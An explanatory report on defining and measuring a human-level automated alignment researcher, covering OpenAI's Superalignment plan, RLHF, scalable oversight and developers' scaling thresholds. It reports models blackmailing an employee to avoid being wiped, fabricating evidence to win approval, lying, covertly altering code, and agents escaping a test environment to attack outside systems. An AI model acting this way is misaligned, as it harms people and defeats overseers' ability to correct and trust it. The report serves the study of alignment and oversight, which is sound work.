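# The human-level automated alignment researcher as a milestone: definition, order of arrival and measurement

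## What alignment researchers do, and why some want to automate the work

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research at roughly human level. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out whether they do. In July 2023, OpenAI gave a new team the goal of building an automated alignment researcher, and several developers now include some version of that goal in their plans. The rough plan is for people to align the first such system themselves, then use it for much of the work on its more capable successors.

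The definition matters because developers intend to act on it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines a plan that resembles several published ones. A developer first builds AI systems that can run alignment experiments and confirms that they are not secretly working toward some other goal. It then uses them to gather evidence that each new generation is safe, and hands over main responsibility for the research once they outperform people at every relevant task. That last step depends on which tasks count as relevant. A company that counts only writing code and running experiments can declare itself on track while neither people nor AI systems can yet tell whether the experiments show that a model is safe.

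### Alignment research and capabilities research

Capabilities research is work on making AI systems more able, cheaper or faster. A model that cannot write a working payroll program is a problem for capabilities researchers, while alignment researchers deal with a model that can write one but skips a check the user asked for, without saying so, because the program then looks finished sooner. In *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor described an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its designer intended it to try to do, however well it succeeds.

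In practice, the same technique often improves both a model's alignment and its capabilities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to do what users ask. They presented this as alignment work because predicting the next word of a web page, which the original model had learned to do, is a different goal. The training also made a better product, since people preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original with 175 billion. At Anthropic, another AI developer, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that similar training improved performance on almost all of their language tests.

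Richard Ngo, in *Defining alignment research*, calls the distinction between alignment and capabilities research fairly confused, and argues that the two terms describe AI systems better than they describe research. This is a good objection to classifying techniques as one or the other, but a weaker objection to distinguishing researchers by their aims. A capabilities researcher wants to know whether a model can do a task, and can usually test this directly, whereas an alignment researcher wants to know which of the actions available to it a model will take, perhaps when a great deal is at stake, and cannot find out by releasing a dangerous system and waiting.

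### The blackmail project

A project that Anthropic published in May 2026 involved most of the kinds of work alignment researchers do. It began with a result from 2025, when the company tested models from many developers in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model handling a company's email reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of the later project, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

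To find a way to stop this behavior, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first looked for its cause in *Teaching Claude Why*, and considered three explanations. Training meant to improve the model's conduct might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might never have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, which included science fiction about treacherous AIs.

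For a numerical measure, the team used three honeypots, staged scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The score was the average share of runs in which the model misbehaved. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had both finished their first stage of training before Anthropic made the blackmail scenario public, so their training data could not have included it. The team also kept a second measure in reserve, an automated audit that checks for a much wider range of misbehavior. If the honeypot score improved and the audit results did not, the model had probably learned only to pass the honeypot tests.

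The team then had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misbehavior fell from 22% to 15%, a surprisingly small drop given that every transcript showed the right behavior in a situation close to the honeypots. When the team trained on responses in which the model also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

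In a third set of training data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. For example, the user asks for advice about a goal they could reach by breaking a rule, and the model answers thoughtfully. Training on three million tokens of this data (a token is a word or a piece of one) lowered the rate to about 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens of the best honeypot transcripts. The model trained on the advice also did better on the wider audit.

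The researchers then had to interpret these results. Training on near-copies of the test had lowered the test score without reducing misbehavior on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of fix risky because it makes the test unreliable and leaves most of the misbehavior in place. They settled on the third explanation for the blackmail, a gap in the safety training. When they reran the ordinary safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off, whereas it should have risen if that training had been teaching blackmail. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Both results fit the third explanation, but a remedy that works is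 only indirect evidence about a cause, and the team says it cannot fully explain why several of its methods succeed.

The last job was to decide what to do with the findings. Anthropic had already trained two released models on honeypot-like data. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. No other released model has been trained on that data. The company turned to broader training material and kept the blackmail test as a check. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on it, which mostly means that researchers can learn little more from the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked beyond blackmail and found four more kinds of failure in models from several developers, including covertly changing code and helping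 a user commit fraud.

The threats in emails that the blackmail project studied are easier to recognize than many other behaviors researchers study, such as lying. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement by a model that knows it to be false. To establish what the model knew, the team asked each question neutrally, recorded the answer as the model's belief, and asked again under pressure. When a second AI model reviewed the resulting labels with access to all the facts, about a quarter of them still changed. A detector that the team trained on some kinds of lie scored 0.95 on those kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds it had not been trained on.

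One difficulty is establishing what a model "knows". In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving examined models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found that many do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Their post on the work gives the example of a model that has learned to call the sky green, which is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Another honesty project, described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, does not depend on detecting lies. The model gives its answer and then a separate confession. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it broke a rule.

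### Training from human feedback, and where it should fail

At the time of the blackmail tests, Claude's safety training was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on ordinary chats. RLHF has three steps, which Ouyang and colleagues described for GPT-3.

1. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer.
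3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores.

Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts in the first step, 33,000 in the second and 31,000 in the third, where no person labels anything. The method is appealing because a modest amount of human judgment can steer a large amount of training.

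RLHF's reliance on human approval is also its weakness, because people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge the models' output from before and after RLHF. The judges had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

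After training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the setup, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the question-answering setups and by 18 points for programs. Although nobody intended it, the question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or make up evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests a hurried judge would think of.

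There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The models were small, and in the programming experiment the reward for passing the two easiest tests stood in for human judgment. The time limits are the most important reason. A passage ran to about 5,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read in three minutes, and people with unlimited time had established the correct answers, so the judges could have done better with more time. But the time limits also make the experiment informative, because they recreate, with easy material, the position people would be in with an AI system whose work they could not check in any amount of time.

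OpenAI had that position in mind when it set up its alignment team. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and that techniques which depend on human supervision will therefore stop working. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, illustrated the worry for lay readers with a superintelligent system that deceives its supervisors into giving it good marks. The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that a model with no plan to deceive anyone can also drift toward persuasive errors, because those errors earn reward.

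The main proposed remedy is scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI assistance to help people judge AI work they could not judge alone. With the long passages, an assistant might find the one sentence that contradicts the model's argument and show it to the judge, who can then decide within the three minutes. In debate, one of the older proposals, two AI systems argue opposite sides until their disagreement narrows to a point small enough for a person to settle. Other methods break a large task into parts and have people check the parts. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that breaking up the task is enough for research, where some of the parts will require judgments on which experts disagree. They grant that it still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

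### The case for automation

Few researchers develop such methods. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's new team with Ilya Sutskever, described its plan in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team was then trying to hire machine learning researchers and engineers who had hardly worked on alignment. People take years to train and work through experiments a few at a time, while a developer with one AI system able to do the job can run as many copies as its computers allow. OpenAI therefore tied the goal to computing power and promised the effort a fifth of what it had secured by then.

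If AI systems take over capabilities research, new models may arrive faster than they do now, and each will need aligning. If humans were still doing the alignment research, they would have less time for each model.

AI models already do some of this work. In the blackmail project, Claude wrote the honeypot scenarios, drafted the users' dilemmas and revised its own advice to fit the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that revision, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. The team chose the problem, proposed the explanations, held a test out of training and decided what a drop in the misbehavior rate meant, all of which an automated alignment researcher would also have to do.

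Leike planned to build one such system and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The route from that first system to aligned superintelligence is usually called bootstrapping. Each generation of AI systems helps to align the next, more capable one, so the first would only need to be good enough to help align a slightly better successor.

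## The target set by OpenAI's Superalignment team

In 2022, more than a year before OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, Jan Leike was working on the company's earlier alignment team. He proposed that researchers stop trying to solve the alignment problem once and for all and aim for a minimal viable product (MVP), the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. The alignment MVP would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

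Leike's premise was that most problems are beyond human researchers, and that a permanent solution to alignment may be too. An alignment MVP would not have to contain that solution. Leike thought it would not have to be smarter than the best human experts either, because a machine can work faster than a person and try more things at once. A researcher could ask it for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best one. This works only if recognizing a good idea is easier than having one, which Leike said was true in his own experience. He also thought the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out.

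He set a fairly low bar for how well aligned the system had to be. It could do its job without access to the open internet, and it did not have to tell researchers everything it knew about a topic as long as it sometimes told them something helpful.

In August 2022, *Our approach to alignment research*, by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, made the idea part of OpenAI's stated plan. OpenAI would train models with human feedback, train other models to help people evaluate them, and eventually train models to do alignment research themselves. The goal was a system that makes faster and better progress on alignment than humans can, which is more than Leike had asked of the MVP, but the plan required only "human-level capabilities in the relevant domains". These statements can both hold if a system that only matches people at each task outpaces them by working faster and in many copies. *Our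 approach to alignment research* does not list the relevant domains, but it notes that many alignment tasks involve only language or code. Leike, Schulman and Wu expected such a narrow system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one.

People would gradually move from producing alignment research to reviewing it, until AI systems did almost all of the thinking. The plan also listed ways it could fail, one of which concerned the target itself: the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless properly aligned. Researchers would then have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could build the tool meant to help them solve it. It also acknowledged underemphasizing interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and robustness, which is whether a model still behaves well in unusual situations. Both were included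 in the plan that OpenAI published the following summer.

### The announcement of July 2023

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, it called its target "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike had defined the MVP by its effect, so a team could have recognized one by noticing that its research was going faster. The new wording changed the criterion for success to a comparison with a human researcher.

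To align the first such system, the company planned to develop a training method, validate the resulting model, and stress test the whole process.

The training method had to work on tasks that people find hard to judge. OpenAI planned to use scalable oversight and to study how a model trained on work people can check behaves on work they can't. In the AXRP interview, recorded soon after the announcement, Leike gave a simple example of scalable oversight, in which one model points out bugs in a program that another model has written.

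Leike also described a way to test whether the second model fails to mention flaws it can detect. A person or another model adds a subtle flaw to a piece of work, so that the researchers have a better and a worse version. They train a model to tell the two apart and record how often it succeeds. They then ask the model to critique the flawed version and record how often it mentions the flaw. If the model can detect many flaws that it does not mention, the "discriminator-critique gap" is large, and its human supervisors are missing problems that it could have shown them. The method does not require an expert who already knows the right answer, which matters in a field where the experts disagree.

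The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that training might produce a model that is good at finding things that look like flaws to people, who would then use it to train more models with the same weakness. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern. He proposed to measure it by deliberately training a model to be deceptive and checking whether the oversight caught it. OpenAI had this kind of experiment in mind for the stress test.

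Validation came before that and relied on tests that developers do not train the model to pass, for much the same reason that the researchers in the blackmail project held back an audit. OpenAI wanted to automate the search for situations in which a model behaves badly and for signs of problems inside it. Leike said these tests had to distinguish a model that is trying to help from one that only pretends to. The tools for looking inside models were still weak. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and Leike said the explanations were mostly not very good.

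For the stress test, the team would train misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them. Leike suggested giving a model a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a command that does nothing. If the model pursued that goal and still passed every check, the checks would not be good enough to catch a model with a harmful goal. If the researchers had to help the model a lot before it could lie consistently, ordinary models were probably still far from being able to do so.

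All three steps are about whether people can trust the system. OpenAI said much less about how capable it had to be, beyond "roughly human-level". Leike told Filan that he was not working on capability, because many others were already trying to make models smarter and he expected them to succeed.

OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, which put the deadline in mid-2027. The automated researcher was a means to that end, so it had to come earlier. Working backward from the deadline in the interview, Leike said that by mid-2025 the team would want to know which techniques could align the automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. By mid-2026, the team would want to have mostly finished building the automated researcher, provided that models were capable enough by then. That left about a year for people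 and AI systems to work out how to align something vastly smarter than either.

OpenAI added in a footnote that solving the problem would include persuading other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that the solution works. Leike said in the interview that independent auditors should check the work, since people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. But the footnote applied only to the final goal. The announcement did not require OpenAI to convince outsiders that an automated alignment researcher was good enough, or safe enough, before using it.

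### How Leike described the level

Filan asked Leike what a human-level automated alignment researcher would be, and whether it would replace team members one by one or take over one type of task after another from everyone on the team. Leike said he pictured it taking over types of task, with AI systems doing a growing share of the work and people concentrating on the rest.

He wanted the share to reach 99% or 99.9% of tasks, because only then would the same number of people produce a hundred or a thousand times as much research. The tasks included both ordinary machine learning work, such as running experiments, and research on questions specific to alignment.

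Leike did not expect the system's skills to resemble any person's. The language models of 2023 already had more factual knowledge than anyone and could translate better than most people, but they were bad at arithmetic. When Filan asked whether it would be a problem if the system were far better than humans at some of its tasks, Leike answered that it would depend on the skills. He did not find broad factual knowledge especially frightening. He was more worried about models that can lie consistently or copy themselves out of the company's computers, and he suggested measuring those skills separately and comparing them with how much the model helps with research.

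Filan then objected that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan toward a goal and understand in detail how AI systems go wrong, and that a system with all of those abilities sounds dangerous. He asked what would be left for it to solve if OpenAI could align it. OpenAI had listed nearly the same worry among the limitations of its 2022 plan. Leike replied that nobody can be sure in what order models will acquire these skills, and that the system might not need long-term goals. It could do small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment, and a fixed procedure could combine the results.

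Filan pointed out that this was in tension with automating 99.9% of the work. Deciding what to do next is a large part of research, and doing it well requires keeping the whole project in mind. Leike said that the instructions for each task could describe the broader goal. During training, a person would judge whether a suggested direction looked promising, rather than wait years to see how the project turned out. This avoids rewarding a model for pursuing a four-year plan, but it depends on people's ability to recognize a good research direction.

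Breaking the work up in this way would probably make the system less capable than it could have been. Leike was willing to accept that, and said the aim was to build something very useful that the team could trust. Unlike a commercial chatbot, an automated alignment researcher would not lose customers if safety made it worse, and the only real alternative is to hire more people, which is much slower.

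Leike expected a roughly human-level system to begin the bootstrapping by working out how to align the next version of itself. He thought that a real solution for superintelligence might look very different from current methods and perhaps include formal guarantees, but he did not expect the system to start by looking for one. Aligning the first system would still leave problems to solve, he argued, because OpenAI would only have to align it for a limited range of research tasks, whereas its successors would need to behave well at everything.

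### What the target left open

Neither the announcement nor the interview specifies what level of human researcher the system has to match. In 2022, Leike wrote that a minimal viable product need not be smarter than the best experts, and in the interview he imagined asking a top researcher questions. Meanwhile, the team was recruiting engineers who had never worked on alignment. A system might match one of those recruits years before it could match the people who directed their work.

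OpenAI also set no limit on cost or speed. Leike hoped that automated researchers might eventually do thousands of years' worth of human work every week. A system that does a person's job but costs ten times the person's salary, or needs a month for a task that takes a person a day, is human-level in one sense but would not help produce that much research.

The 99% figure also needs a list of tasks and a way to weight them. Tasks could be weighted equally, by the hours people now spend on them, or by how much each contributes to the result. Debugging code can take most of a week. Choosing the question may take only an afternoon, but a bad choice can make the rest of the week's work worthless. A system that did all of the debugging but didn't choose the question would therefore score much higher if tasks were weighted by hours than if they were weighted by contribution.

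Leike had doubts about using alignment researchers to grade the automated researcher's work. He told Filan that experts disagree a lot, may be wrong, and are too few and too expensive to label much data. The gap between the flaws a model detects and the flaws it mentions is useful for testing oversight, but a model could report every flaw it detected in other people's experiments and still design poor ones.

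Some of this vagueness did little harm in 2023, because a team that hands over its tasks one at a time does not need to know exactly when its tools became equivalent to a researcher. But Leike's schedule had the system mostly finished by mid-2026. Without a standard for "finished", two people could agree on everything the system had done and still disagree about whether the team was on time.

### The compute pledge and the end of the team

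OpenAI had been more specific about resources. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the following four years. That amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company acquired more. If the total grew tenfold, the share would fall to 2%.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit*, 2024) and that the change had begun weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

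Leike gave a different account when he resigned, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

A few days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its computing power came through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

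The same source said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant equal amounts each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all of it in the fourth year. In the second case, the company could have given the team very little for three years without technically breaking its promise.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. One source said the team had been short from the start. Five others said the shortage became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then took him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and did not return to work, so the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its budget.

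All of these people spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike and William Saunders, another former employee, complained about the shortage under their own names. In testimony to the US Senate, Saunders (2024) said the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Neither gave a percentage, so their accounts are better evidence of a shortage than of any particular figure.

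That summer, US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. This would be much more than 20% of what it had secured by July 2023. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise, NDTV reported. He also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, rather than one team.

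The original announcement offers some support for this. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. On that reading, the company could keep its promise while giving the team very little, so Kwon's letter does not contradict Kahn's sources. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence and described its work on the safety of current products as additional to that. Kwon's letter applied the promise to AI safety in general. If testing the next version of ChatGPT counts, the pledge is much easier to keep, and keeping it would show little about how much computing power went toward the automated researcher.

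OpenAI's priorities had also changed. Leike had told Filan that his team worked on a problem the company did not have yet. When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that OpenAI needed rigorous testing and a very tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models already in development than on working out how to make future ones safe.

### The deadline in late 2026

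As of December 2026, the deadline is seven months away. Under Leike's schedule, an automated alignment researcher was to be mostly finished by the summer of 2026. The team that set the deadline no longer exists, and OpenAI has since set new targets for automating research.

In 2023, Leike said that he would not be very worried if the team missed its deadline because models were still too weak to help. The team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found that it was not smart enough to be of much help. If models had stayed that weak, the project would have taken longer, but superintelligence would also have been further away. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays, a measure of the work its AI agents do, for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). The figure does not show how much of that work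 was alignment research or how good it was, but it makes weak models an unconvincing explanation for a missed deadline.

OpenAI's leaders do not talk as if they are about to solve the problem. On the day the company published that figure, its chief scientist, Pachocki, called for the whole industry to slow down. His essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), which discusses the difficulty of keeping AI aligned, also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In late November, Altman and Brockman said that AI companies should agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

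Filan asked Leike what would happen if the models were ready by 2027 but the alignment methods were not. Leike said that the team would have to tell the public it had missed its goal, and that much would then depend on the state of the world and whether there was some way to get more time.

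## How developers state the target now

In October 2025, OpenAI set two new targets for automating research. Sam Altman said in a livestream that it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Altman called these goals the core of OpenAI's research program, whereas the automated alignment researcher had been the goal of one team in 2023. Neither new target has "alignment" in its name.

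### OpenAI's intern and researcher

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had its research intern, which it defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under ...". It said that some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system itself may need much less time.

This definition leaves some of the hardest parts of research to people, who have to choose the question and describe it clearly enough for the system to work on. In Anthropic's blackmail project, an automated research intern could have trained Claude Sonnet 4 on each set of transcripts and reported how often the model misbehaved afterward. It would not have needed to think of the three possible explanations for the blackmail, or to suspect that a good score on the honeypots might mean very little.

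OpenAI based the announcement on its own measurements, but did not say which of them were decisive or what result would have meant missing the target. It reported that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The definition allows for this, since an intern works under direction. But it sets no limit on the amount of direction, so a system could qualify whether it needs one correction a day or one every ten minutes.

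The automated AI researcher has no definition of this kind. OpenAI wants it to work "under human supervision" and to advance both alignment and deep learning, the type of machine learning behind current models. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. This is Kahn's interpretation, but it fits what OpenAI says is missing. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal part of what the agents produce. Those decisions take research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. OpenAI has not said how much research taste the system due in 2028 must have.

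OpenAI gives alignment as one of the reasons to build the automated researcher, which it says "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That holds only if general skill at AI research carries over to alignment. The target doesn't require OpenAI to use the system for alignment, or to show that it does alignment research well.

Trustworthiness, the subject of all three steps of the 2023 plan, is also missing from the definition of the intern. OpenAI separately promises to slow or stop development if it cannot adequately safeguard what it is building. It acted on this promise in the summer of 2026, after a swarm of its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised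 its own research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Seven weeks later, it declared that it had a research intern, which was consistent with the definition because a system can meet it without being safe to leave unsupervised.

OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. It also says it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

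### Leike's target at Anthropic

Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, still wants an automated alignment researcher. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post on a personal newsletter, Leike describes the current goal as building a model that is "as good as us at alignment research" and aligned enough that the team trusts the model more than themselves to do the research well.

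The 2023 announcement did not specify which humans a human-level system has to match. Under this target, they are the people who already work on alignment at Anthropic. The target also requires much more trust than Leike's 2022 minimal viable product did.

Leike argues that this goal is far easier than aligning superintelligence directly. The team can read and understand what a human-level system is doing, because alignment research is the team's own field. And if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, so can a system at their level. The argument depends on humans being able to do this, and in 2022 Leike suspected that a permanent solution might be beyond them. The argument also assumes that people have time to read the system's work. A team can check what one system produces, but it cannot read the output of thousands of copies, so it would have to trust work it had not checked.

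According to Leike, the automated alignment researcher is already "in sight". At the start of 2025, people wrote most of the alignment team's research code by hand. By the time of the post, Claude was writing almost all of it and doing most of the transcript reading. It could also mostly run standard procedures on its own, such as testing a model or training it on examples. Every generation since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed the team's research brainstorming interview. Leike expects to get the rest of the way through many small improvements to existing models.

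An informal poll described in a footnote to the post gives a rough idea of how far there was to go. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Evidently, a model that passed the interview still could not do the job, because one that could do a team member's work would be worth more than a quarter of the team, given how many copies the company could run.

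Leike's main doubt concerns fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria that experts agree on. He describes alignment research as a hard fuzzy task and admits that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025, although much of its scalable oversight work was about them. He still expects large gains, because decisions that need taste take up only a very small fraction of the team's time, and models could make up for poor taste by trying many things and keeping the best. Like the 99% figure, this estimate would change if tasks were weighted by their contribution to the result instead of by hours.

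Anthropic has a partial test for the trust half of the goal, called automated auditing, in which one model tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available. Claude models improved a great deal on this measure between May and November 2025. Leike does not give a score at which the team would trust a model more than it trusts itself.

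### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's formal statement about automated research is a warning threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. One of them is the ability to automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large and excellent research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses this only for AI research. Under the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, it can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

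- **Replacement:** its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration:** AI progress speeds up dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with automated AI research.

The definition of acceleration requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The normal rate is the faster of the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

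Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, which takes more than doubling a normal year's gain. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these improvements are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years multiply to 81, so a year at the doubled rate has to bring an increase of roughly 81-fold, while doubling the ninefold gain would give only 18-fold. Anthropic also warns against confusing a doubled rate of progress with doubled researcher productivity, because twice as much input does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

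A model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff could also replace its alignment researchers. The acceleration route, however, counts only progress in capabilities. Anthropic would meet that threshold if AI systems doubled the pace of capabilities research without contributing anything to alignment, but not if they transformed only alignment research.

Anthropic has revised its threshold several times. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), in March 2025 it split an earlier version into one threshold for fully automating entry-level research work, which is fairly close to OpenAI's intern, and another for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the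 whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

### The announcement of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

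A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain, and said the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic therefore crossed its line for automated research while saying it had no system that could do its researchers' jobs.

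Letting expectations count is reasonable because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for them will strengthen its safeguards late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the prospectus does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

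Anthropic may have reached the threshold even earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which had access to a private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

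Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to log all critical AI development work, have AI systems search the logs for concerning behavior by employees or other AI systems, and run regular alignment assessments. It also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer would make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic notes that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind such arguments, so developers should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. It says it cannot commit to the industry standard on its own.

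### Google DeepMind, and the targets compared

Google DeepMind's position is more tentative. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan published in April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company wrote that it was plausible that AI systems would speed up AI research so much that people had little time to notice and fix problems. AI might then have to take over more of the safety work. They said their approach was not mainly aimed at building a system to do safety research, but that others could adapt it for that purpose. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also includes a warning level, similar to Anthropic's replacement route, for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

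| | OpenAI: research intern | OpenAI: AI researcher | Leike: alignment researcher | Anthropic: policy threshold | Google DeepMind: 2025 safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | AI research | Deep learning and alignment | Alignment research | AI research | Safety work, as one possible use of AI |
| **Level** | Well-defined tasks, some worth a few days of skilled work | Not defined | As good as Anthropic's alignment team | Replaces all research staff, or progress doubles | Not set |
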